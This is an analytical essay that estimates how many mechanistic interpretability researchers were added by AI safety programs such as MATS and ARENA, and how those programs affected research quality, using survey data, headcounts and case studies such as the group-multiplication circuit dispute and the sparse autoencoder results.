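The second figure matches the published 78% only by chance. It is very unlikely to be right, because people who did well are usually more willing to answer a survey about their careers. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to have a publication of this kind, the share would be about 39%.

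Even 24% is a high estimate of MATS's effect, because it combines "possibly" and "probably" answers, and MATS did not publish the split. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a paper would not exist without MATS could honestly answer "possibly". Also, the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which can take anywhere from an afternoon to several months to produce.

The survey covers all of MATS, not just interpretability. If mechanistic interpretability made up about a fifth of all four programs, as it did in summer 2023, between 8 and 25 people had an interpretability publication that possibly or probably depended on MATS. They would be a useful addition to a field with perhaps 50 full-time jobs in 2024, but far too few to explain most of its growth.

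In its report on the next program, in winter 2023–24, MATS described what participants might otherwise have done. Some 24% might have done alignment research on their own without a mentor, and 13% with one. Some 21% might have worked at a technology company on something else, and 13% might have taken classes. People could give several answers, so between 24% and 37% had independent alignment research in mind. MATS probably gave them better supervision and company. It is more likely to have changed the careers of those who would have gone to a technology company.

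A second survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, and MATS analysed 106 of them by cohort. About 64% had published since the program, close to the earlier figure, although the most recent participants had had little time to do so. The survey also asked how MATS had helped:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
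| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

MATS concluded that alumni credited skills less often than connections and credentials. Skills were the most common single answer, with 32 mentions, but the résumé, connections and references together got 75. So a large part of what alumni valued was becoming visible to employers. Visibility helps the alumni, but it adds researchers to the field only if employers would otherwise have missed them and hired nobody as good.

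The survey's employment figures are too inconsistent to use. The table shows 83% to 100% of each cohort working at AI safety organisations, while the summary gives 50% to 80% or more. MATS advises readers to treat the results as an upper bound on its impact.

### Why rejected applicants matter

Programs pick people who are likely to do well, so many of their graduates would have done well anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) checked the published results of 17 programs, including MATS and ARENA. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants, and only two gave a response rate for their survey. Thomas-Walters considered MATS one of the most transparent programs, and was struck by its finding that 30% of alumni would have come without a stipend. People that motivated might well have found another way into the field.

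If 60% of a program's participants work in the field 18 months later, and 45% of equally promising people who did not attend do too, the program raised the figure by only 15 percentage points. Three-quarters of its apparent successes would have happened without it. A survey of participants cannot measure the 45% because it leaves out the people who did not attend.

Applicants who narrowly missed a place are the easiest group to compare with participants. Someone ranked just below the cutoff is probably about as able and motivated as someone just above it, because selectors can't judge people that precisely. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale of promise. The average rating hardly changed over time, but individual ratings typically changed by more than a point. One of the two who turned out strongest was initially rated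 "below average".

With enough applicants, an evaluator can plot later outcomes against application scores. Outcomes should improve gradually as scores rise, and any sudden jump at the cutoff is probably the program's doing:

effect ≈ share still in the field just above the cutoff − share in the field just below it

Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It doesn't require anyone to reject a good applicant on purpose. The programs already have the scores, and evaluators can often find the outcomes on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings.

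The main difficulty is getting a large enough sample. With 30 people on each side of the cutoff and the rates above, the 15-point difference would have a standard error of about 13 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 200 on each side, the standard error would fall to about 5 points. A single ARENA course is far too small for this comparison, but several years of MATS applications might be enough. Thomas-Walters suggests combining data from several programs.

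Rejected applicants also try again. In summer 2026, 569 of about 2,200 applicants had applied to the program before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. If people who narrowly miss one year get in the next, or attend ARENA in the meantime, the comparison will measure the effect of starting earlier or of attending one program instead of another. The comparison also applies only to people near the cutoff. A program's best few participants may produce much of its research, and few rejected applicants resemble them.

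Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to find people who would otherwise never have been hired. That is a sensible goal for an organisation that believes time is short. Researchers could also test whether MATS achieves it by comparing how long participants and a comparison group took to find a first job. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

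A program may change a person's career without changing the size of the field. If Anthropic had already decided to hire ten people in 2023, it would probably have hired someone else if a MATS graduate had not been available. The program's contribution would then be the difference in quality between the two candidates. A program adds more when good applicants are scarce, or when its graduates create positions for others.

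Some MATS alumni have started organisations. In the 2024 survey, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that it "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Jesse Hoogland thought that something like the research agenda of Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside networks during training, would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had probably sped it up by more than a year. In 2025 Timaeus had about eight staff and Bloom's Decode Research had two, together making up ten of the 122 interpretability staff in the headcount. Apollo is larger but is counted under evaluations, and Sharkey, who worked there, had been doing interpretability before it existed.

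### Other reasons the field grew

The boom in language models would have produced a lot of interpretability research even without any programs. At the five conferences they studied, Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year about language models up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. They argue that interest in understanding these models grows as the models become larger and more important.

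Khanbayov and Kurban's data also show other technical topics growing just as fast. Between 2023 and 2025, papers on state space models, an alternative to the transformer, rose from 3 to 42. Papers on flow matching, a way of training models that generate images and other data, rose from 1 to 118. Neither subject had anything like MATS's interpretability streams. They chose these topics for their rapid growth, so the topics are not a fair sample, but they show that a technical subject can grow this fast through ordinary academic and commercial channels.

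Interpretability was also growing before most of the routes existed. The preprint count doubled from 34 in 2020 to 69 in 2021. The first MATS program began in the winter of 2021–22, and REMIX, ARENA and Nanda's list came later. Doubling from 34 is easier than doubling from 300, but the timing makes it hard to credit the programs with starting the growth.

Open models such as GPT-2 and Pythia also helped the field grow by keeping research cheap. They cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 had been available since 2019 and few people studied its circuits before 2022. The programs also depended on these models. Beginners needed both a model to study and someone to explain how to study it, so it makes little sense to give all the credit to either the models or the programs.

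Hiring by companies probably did more than any single program to create full-time jobs. Anthropic's interpretability team grew from 17 people in April 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Another 57 of the 122 people in the headcount worked at organisations founded in 2024, most of them at Goodfire and Transluce. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes the same wave of start-ups. It traces about $268 million of venture investment in AI safety start-ups generally, but only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability. These jobs also gave students a reason to learn the subject, although programs made hiring easier by training and testing some of the candidates beforehand.

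University researchers account for much of the published work. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text was available, only 150 had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders on the list, compared with five of nine in 2019. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* concludes that most of the growth comes from researchers without such links. These figures cover all of AI safety, but a recent interpretability review by Barez and colleagues fits the pattern, with 18 of its 27 authors affiliated with a university. Some academics may have learned from ARENA's free exercises or used TransformerLens without mentioning it in their acknowledgments, so free materials may have influenced more than those 150 papers.

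Publicity drew in many more people than the programs could accept. MATS had 461 applicants for summer 2023 and about 2,200 for summer 2026 (more than 1,600 excluding repeat applicants), while the number of places roughly doubled. MATS applicants are interested in many kinds of AI safety, so these figures are weak evidence of interest in interpretability in particular. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that there was already a lot of excitement about interpretability when he entered the field, which was still tiny. He then added to that excitement with podcasts, talks and his open-problem list, so some of the publicity came from the routes themselves.

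Newcomers also have more alternatives than they did in 2022. Thomas-Walters quotes an estimate by Weronika Żurek that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programs in 2026. MATS's summer intake of about 120 is around 5% of that. Newcomers can also join weekend hackathons. As these options multiply, each program makes less difference on its own because the people it rejects can go elsewhere, though all of them together could still make a large difference. Żurek also thinks that experienced mentors are scarcer than junior researchers. If so, training someone like Conmy, who went on to supervise others, is worth much more than filling one more junior position.

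### A judgement for each route

The estimates below are judgements about how many of the people working on mechanistic interpretability at the end of 2025 would not have been doing so without a particular route. The percentages assume that the field then had between 300 and 500 people, which is one reading of "hundreds".

| Route | People added | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 20 to 50 | 4% to 17% |
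| ARENA's taught course | 5 to 15 | 1% to 5% |
| Nanda's 2022 list | 0 to 10 | 0% to 3% |
| REMIX | 0 to 5 | 0% to 2% |
| The lists of 2024 and 2025 | 0 to 3 | 0% to 1% |

Between 100 and 150 MATS participants had probably worked on interpretability by the end of 2025, based on the number of projects and talks on the subject. The estimate assumes that between a fifth and a third of them are in the field because of the program. The survey's lower bound of 24% is within that range. The 39% figure is above it, but many of the people it includes answered only "possibly", and a good number of participants would have done alignment research on their own without the program.

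ARENA's second through sixth courses had about 115 participants in total. If a quarter of them went into interpretability, that is about 29 people. The estimate assumes that between a fifth and a half of those 29 would not have entered the field without the course. Some went on to MATS and may be counted in both the ARENA and MATS rows.

The figure for REMIX is low because its best-known participants were already researchers and Redwood soon stopped working on interpretability. The spreadsheet for Nanda's list shows only a few people who signed up for a problem and probably finished it, and anyone who read far enough to sign up was already interested. The later lists mostly reached people who were in the field or applying to join it. They may have changed what those people worked on without bringing more people into the field.

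After allowing for overlaps, the routes together probably added between 25 and 75 people, or roughly 5% to 25% of the field. This estimate excludes people who would have entered by 2025 anyway but came a year or two earlier because of the routes, and it excludes the effect of Nanda's getting-started guide, TransformerLens and ARENA's online exercises. Those resources also reached university researchers who never attended a program, and they may have brought in more people than ARENA's course and REMIX combined. Nobody has counted how many of their users would have entered the field without them.

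## What the programs and lists did to research quality

Adding researchers to a field helps only if their research is good. Their claims should be true, their problems worth working on, and their results useful to somebody, and they should know what others have already done. Programs could easily have improved research in some of these ways and made it worse in others.

### A MATS paper on how networks combine shuffles

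Research groups rarely take apart the same network and compare answers, but several did so with one early MATS project. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. MATS supported Bilal Chughtai throughout the project, and Nanda supervised it.

The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form a group, so doing any two in succession has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles, g and h, and has to output that single shuffle, gh. There are 14,400 possible pairs.

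Mathematicians can assign each shuffle g a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying matrices matches combining shuffles: ρ(g)ρ(h) = ρ(gh). Such an assignment is a representation, and every group has a few basic ones. One for five cards is just a sign, +1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Another, the "standard" representation, uses 4-by-4 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works like this:

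1. Look up ρ(g) and ρ(h).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(gh).
3. Give each possible answer c the score tr(ρ(gh)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c = gh, because the two matrices then cancel out.

Their evidence looked strong. In the network they studied most closely, the scores predicted from the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and nearly all the input weights fitted the same two representations. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard ρ(gh), the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. They then examined networks of two designs on seven groups and concluded that all used this algorithm, although networks trained from different random starting points often chose different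 representations.

Step 2 was the weak point. A layer of neurons adds up its inputs and sets negative totals to zero, so it has no direct way to multiply matrices. Chughtai and colleagues explained how neurons could do the multiplication for the sign. For the 4-by-4 matrices, they showed mainly that ρ(gh) was present in the neurons' activity, and it accounted for only 11.3% of the variation there.

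### A rival explanation

Ten months later, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) described a different mechanism in the same kind of network. The team, from the research group EleutherAI and two universities, noticed that each neuron's input from a single shuffle took only a few distinct values. Each neuron was sorting shuffles into cosets, which are equal-sized classes such as "all shuffles that move the card in slot 5 to slot 1".

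A neuron can use this to test whether the combined shuffle moves the card in slot 5 to slot 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some slot k. The second moves the card in some slot m to slot 1. The combination passes the test only if k and m are the same slot. So the neuron adds one number for k and another for m:

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added if this is k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
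| Number added if this is m | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is zero exactly when k = m. A positive total activates the neuron, and a negative total activates a second neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, the network can rule out every answer that moves slot 5 to slot 1. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of slots, and together they leave only one possible answer.

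Stander and colleagues tested this by altering 128 trained networks. As expected, accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed the signs of both shuffles' numbers, and fell to zero when they reversed only one shuffle's, which should ruin the cancellation. They also replaced the rule that sets negative totals to zero with one that drops the minus sign, which lets one neuron do the work of two. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement the matrix account does not predict.

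Stander and colleagues could also explain why the earlier evidence had been convincing. Weights that are constant on cosets also tend to fit a few representations, so the correlations appear even if the network never multiplies a matrix. Apart from the sign representation, they found no lookup table of matrices and no matrix multiplication. ICML accepted the two papers a year apart. Stander and colleagues concluded that even here it was "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

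### What survived

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) took up the dispute in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, and did part of the work during MATS. They found that both earlier groups were right about individual neurons. Each neuron uses a single representation, and its weights are also constant on cosets. But neither group had correctly described how the neurons work together.

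The missing piece was a small set of vectors that the matrices move onto one another, much as rotating a tetrahedron moves its corners. For five cards and the standard representation, the set has five evenly spaced vectors. The network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of them, u and v, and together these neurons give answer c the score

−Σ (u · ρ(g⁻¹ c h⁻¹) v) × ReLU[w · (u − v)]

where w is a fixed vector and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If c is the right answer, g⁻¹ c h⁻¹ leaves every card in place and its matrix changes nothing. The first factor is then largest when u and v are the same vector, but for those pairs the second factor is zero. The right answer therefore avoids the largest penalties, and wrong answers generally do not.

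This also explained a 2023 finding by Chughtai and colleagues that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so the network needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

Wu and colleagues then used a harder test than either earlier group. They wrote a program that builds an idealised network following their explanation exactly, calculates the right answer's lead over the alternatives in that network, and sets a limit on how much the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is bigger than that limit, the real network must be right. A good explanation should make this check faster than trying all 14,400 questions, and it took 0.75 seconds instead of 2.20.

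The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on five cards. It guaranteed nothing for most of the rest, and many of these networks turned out not to fit the explanation. A similar program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. This does not refute the coset account, because the program may have assumed too bad a case for whatever the account left unspecified. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's alterations on a network that the coset account cannot describe and got similar results, so the alterations were weaker evidence than they had seemed.

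Later theory supports part of the 2023 paper. He, Wang and colleagues proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) that, in an idealised version of the training, each neuron almost certainly settles on a single representation. Their network squares its neurons' inputs and trains on every question, whereas the disputed networks use ReLU and train on only some.

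| Claim by Chughtai and colleagues | What later work found |
|---|---|
| Each neuron uses one representation | Wu and colleagues confirmed it, and He and colleagues proved it for an idealised network |
| The neurons multiply matrices | Stander and colleagues found this only for the sign, and Wu and colleagues described a different mechanism |
| Networks use the same algorithm for every group | Wu and colleagues verified their own account for about half the networks they trained on one group |
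| The choice of representations varies between training runs | It stands, and Wu and colleagues explained some of the preferences |

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) consider the 2023 claim of universality refuted, but still propose a general account of how networks do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Different networks had seemed to do this in different ways, but they argue that all of them use neurons that respond to "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that lie close together when one goes round the clock in steps of a certain size. Each set narrows down the answer, and a fairly small number of step sizes is enough to find it. This is a weaker claim than the original, because a broad description is easier to satisfy than a specific circuit. That it extends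 to other groups is still a conjecture.

This episode is mixed evidence about MATS. A trainee's paper claimed too much, and outsiders found the problem within a year. MATS participants then helped to produce the best account so far. The outsiders had also overclaimed, by writing that they had completely reverse-engineered their networks, so trainees were not alone in this. The MATS researchers did not discourage criticism. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions, and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

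But few papers from the programs have had this much scrutiny. Group operations are unusually easy to check, because researchers can try every input and the mathematics is well understood. If four kinds of evidence could mislead careful people here, similar evidence about a circuit in a language model deserves less confidence than it usually gets, whether or not the people who found it came through a program.

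### Easy tasks in small models

Shlegeris worried about streetlight interpretability, in which people would choose behaviours because they were easy to explain. GPT-2 small was the obvious model to use for this, and a beginner's circuit would be of little interest if it existed only there. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Michael Hanna and colleagues tested whether such circuits persist as a model trains and appear in larger models. Hanna had found the greater-than circuit at REMIX.

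The study used the Pythia models, whose developers saved 154 snapshots of each model as it trained on 300 billion tokens. It looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on four tasks that included greater-than comparison and indirect object identification. A circuit had to preserve at least 80% of the whole model's performance. To search so many snapshots, the study estimated each connection's importance with a fast approximation instead of patching connections one at a time.

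Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names to the output after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The model stayed good at the task because other heads took over. A list of the heads in a circuit can therefore go out of date if training continues.

The models' method was more stable. Tigges and colleagues split the indirect-object circuit into three steps and measured how much of each step's effect came from the expected kinds of head. The shares were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, choosing the name. None changed dramatically during training, and they were also high in the larger models. However, the 160-million-parameter model did not use the heads that detect a repeated name, but the larger models did. One kind of head that made GPT-2 small worse at the task made the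 Pythia models better at it.

This is good evidence that the indirect-object circuit is not a quirk of GPT-2 small, but much weaker evidence about language models in general. The researchers followed the method closely on only one task, and chose all four tasks because small models could do them. A harder task may have many possible solutions, and different models may learn different ones. All the models also came from one family with the same design and training data. So circuits for easy tasks seem to carry over to somewhat larger models, but hard tasks may not have such tidy circuits.

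Easy circuits have also let researchers check new methods against a known answer, a use that few people stressed in 2022. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested a cross-layer transcoder on the greater-than task. A cross-layer transcoder replaces a model's MLP layers with sparse features, each of which can affect all later layers. The one used for GPT-2 small had 589,824 features. The researchers picked out the most influential features for the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and checked what each did for other start years.

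Some features looked right. The one that most influenced the answer "18" was active on later dates in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. But on its own, this feature favoured large numbers whatever the start year, so it could promote 62 after a start year of 90. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues had studied did take the start year into account. The researchers were unsure why the two differed. Without the earlier paper, they might have labelled this a greater-than feature.

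*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used GPT-2 small's known circuits in a similar way. Khadka trained a software agent to find important attention heads by switching them off one at a time. The agent was rewarded for damaging the model's performance on the task, minus any damage to its predictions on ordinary text. On the indirect-object task, the agent's top ten heads included three of the four that steer attention away from the wrong name, but none of the three main name movers. When Khadka ranked all 144 heads by the damage from removing each one alone, the best-known name mover came 138th, because backup heads take over when one name mover is missing. Khadka could see what the method missed because the circuit was already known.

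A circuit used as an answer key can be wrong. The indirect-object circuit did badly under causal scrubbing, so a new method whose results differ from it may have found something real. Developers may also end up with methods that work well on the two famous circuits and poorly elsewhere. Even so, those circuits, from 2022 and 2023, have stayed in use longer than most beginners' exercises.

It is harder to say whether the programs made people crowd onto easy tasks. REMIX deliberately encouraged this, but MATS's list of research from summer 2024 is more varied. One participant, Maximilian Li, worked on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. The researchers found an internal plan that predicted the network's moves about 50 steps ahead, and found that the network sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level to gain time to compute. This network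 is also small, but planning is much closer to what safety researchers worry about than completing a sentence with the right name.

### Sparse autoencoders

Trainees crowded onto sparse autoencoders more visibly than onto any one circuit. The 2023 MATS paper helped make the method popular, and MATS lists at least three more papers on it from summer 2024 alone. Two were the BatchTopK paper and the work on description length. In the third, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager worked with Samuel Marks and Nanda on a better way to judge sparse autoencoders. They started from a test in which a person looks through the features a classifier uses and switches off those irrelevant to its task. If the features are good, this should stop the classifier from relying on a misleading cue. Karvonen and colleagues automated the test by having a language model choose which features to switch off.

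In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which read the model's activations directly, at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The test included kinds of prompt that the detector had not seen in training. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The researchers included Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Callum McDougall, so people who had built or come through these routes into the field helped to find the problem.

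The paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, which began in MATS, pointed in the same direction. Newer sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers warned that this measure of progress may be a poor guide to whether the autoencoders help with the tasks people care about. That matters for work like BatchTopK, whose main result was better reconstruction. MATS lists 48 citations for the BatchTopK paper, so other researchers took an interest in it, but they may have been refining a method by the wrong measure.

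Another result casts doubt on part of the original motivation, the belief that single neurons are poor units for describing a circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the MLP layer's output as the neuron baseline. That output is a mixture of the values the layer first computes for each neuron. Using those values instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating importance as well, neuron circuits were as small and as accurate as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

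They tested this mainly on whether Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, where about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. The task is simple, and a circuit with few neurons is not necessarily easy to understand. Cunningham and colleagues had instead measured whether people or models could describe what a feature responds to, and their finding may still hold. But sparse autoencoders require extra training and neurons don't, so researchers who favour sparse autoencoders now have to show that they work better than neurons.

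These results are a serious setback for people who hoped sparse autoencoders would give a complete and accurate list of the concepts a model uses. They are less of a setback for those who used the method to get a quick first impression. It may group things oddly, but researchers can switch to a more exact method once they know what to look for.

Defenders of the method also point to cases where suitable labels are hard to get. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender, and every available example has the same bias. Researchers can't train an ordinary probe to separate gender from profession without examples that break this pattern, but they can find the features that look like gender and switch them off. This is an advantage in principle, but deleting gendered words also works well on that task. Researchers willing to spend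 months on interpretability could also often spend the same months collecting better examples.

The programs are partly to blame for how long people worked on sparse autoencoders before testing them properly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were doing the same, though, and trainees mostly followed their mentors. When many trainees work under a few mentors, they tend to pick up the mentors' mistakes as well as their skills. But when Nanda changed his mind, his stream changed direction too, and one of its projects produced some of the evidence against the earlier work.

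### Earlier work and insularity

Academics had been studying probes for years by then, and the journal *Computational Linguistics* published a review of their strengths and weaknesses in 2022. This partly supports Saphra and Wiegreffe's complaint that the newer community often ignored earlier research. People who knew that research well might have compared sparse autoencoders with good probes sooner.

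The complaint doesn't apply to every program paper. Chughtai and colleagues discussed several academic methods for comparing what different networks have learned, and explained why they preferred to reverse-engineer the networks instead. They were wrong about the network itself, and reading more of the literature would probably not have prevented the mistake. Wu and colleagues cite a different criticism, made in 2023 by Stephen Casper among others, that researchers often rely on intuition to decide whether an explanation is good. That criticism fits the group-operations dispute better.

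In a 2025 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, Celia Ford extended the criticism of insularity to AI safety research in general. Ford argued that by building their own institutions, safety researchers had escaped academia's burdens but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Readers disagreed in the comments. One wrote that most MATS participants publish at main conferences, and that the others do work that academics find uninteresting. MATS's 2024 survey only weakly supports the first claim, because LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, though participants may have published more in formal venues since then.

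Another reader thought the criticism was a few years out of date. Programs used to recruit mainly from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, but BlueDot Impact, for example, now advertises on LinkedIn. The reader also noted that a range of companies, government institutes, nonprofits and universities now do safety research, and doubted that academia was any less insular. These are fair points about who enters the field, but someone who comes through LinkedIn may well get the same reading list as everyone else.

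Someone who runs an AI safety program agreed with Ford. This person had supported interpretability teams at AI Safety Camp in 2021, and now thought that progress had stalled at explaining small parts of a model on artificially narrow inputs. That describes the greater-than and indirect-object work reasonably well, but Nanda's recent projects less well. The commenter also thought that safety researchers overvalued quick progress within existing approaches and spent too little time checking their assumptions. This is one person's impression, but it is worth taking seriously because the person runs a program.

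### Short deadlines and unfinished projects

Programs give people reasons to hurry. A MATS participant with eight weeks left before applying for an extension or a job has an incentive to choose a task that will produce a clear result, and to write up the result before trying hard to disprove it.

There is little direct evidence of how much harm this does, but the probing project is suggestive. A few months before the paper, the researchers had published a post that was more favourable to sparse autoencoders, and their results became "substantially more negative" as they did more work. If they had stopped after the post, it would have misled people. Wu and colleagues discovered that they did not understand about half of their networks only because they tried to prove their explanation and failed. Both groups had time to continue. MATS's extension gives researchers that time, so it probably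 improves the research as well as helping people finish their papers.

Many projects are never published, as happened at REMIX. Dropping a bad project is often the right decision, but the published papers can then give a false picture of the models. If ten pairs each study a different behaviour and only the two that find tidy circuits write papers, readers will think tidy circuits are common. Something like this happened at Redwood Research, where the indirect-object circuit became famous while the messy findings about "is" and "was" stayed mostly unpublished.

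A short public note about each abandoned project would help with this. Writing one would take a participant an afternoon and might save the next person several weeks.

### What a fair comparison would need

This evidence doesn't show whether program papers are better or worse than others, and no study seems to have compared them with similar papers from elsewhere. The well-known examples are a poor sample, because people remember the best papers and those that went wrong in interesting ways.

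A fair comparison would start from projects rather than papers, so that it includes abandoned work. MATS could list every interpretability project its participants began in 2023 and 2024, and evaluators could compare these with doctoral students' first interpretability projects from the same years. They would match the two groups on subject, time spent, available computing power and the researchers' previous experience. Without matching on experience, the comparison would mostly measure whom MATS selects.

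Evaluators who do not know where a project came from would then answer four questions about each one:

- Does the main result hold up when another team repeats the experiment and adds one harder test, which they have chosen before seeing the outcome?
- Would experienced researchers from inside and outside the AI safety community have considered the problem worth the time?
- Did the researchers miss earlier work that would have changed what they did?
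- Has anyone else used the result within two years, and did it do better than a simple alternative?

Hiding a project's origin would be difficult because many readers would recognise the better-known papers. Repeating the experiments would be the most expensive part, although AI agents can now do much of the programming.

The study would also need to be large. If the main result held up in 60% of the outside projects and 45% of the program ones, detecting the gap reliably would take about 200 projects in each group. MATS has led far too few conference papers for that, so the study would have to include workshop papers, forum posts and unpublished work.

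Even then, it would not show that a program caused the difference. Showing that would again require comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and there are probably too few of those applicants for a firm answer about interpretability alone. But evaluators could at least learn how often each group's results survive a serious attempt to refute them, which nobody currently knows for any part of the field.
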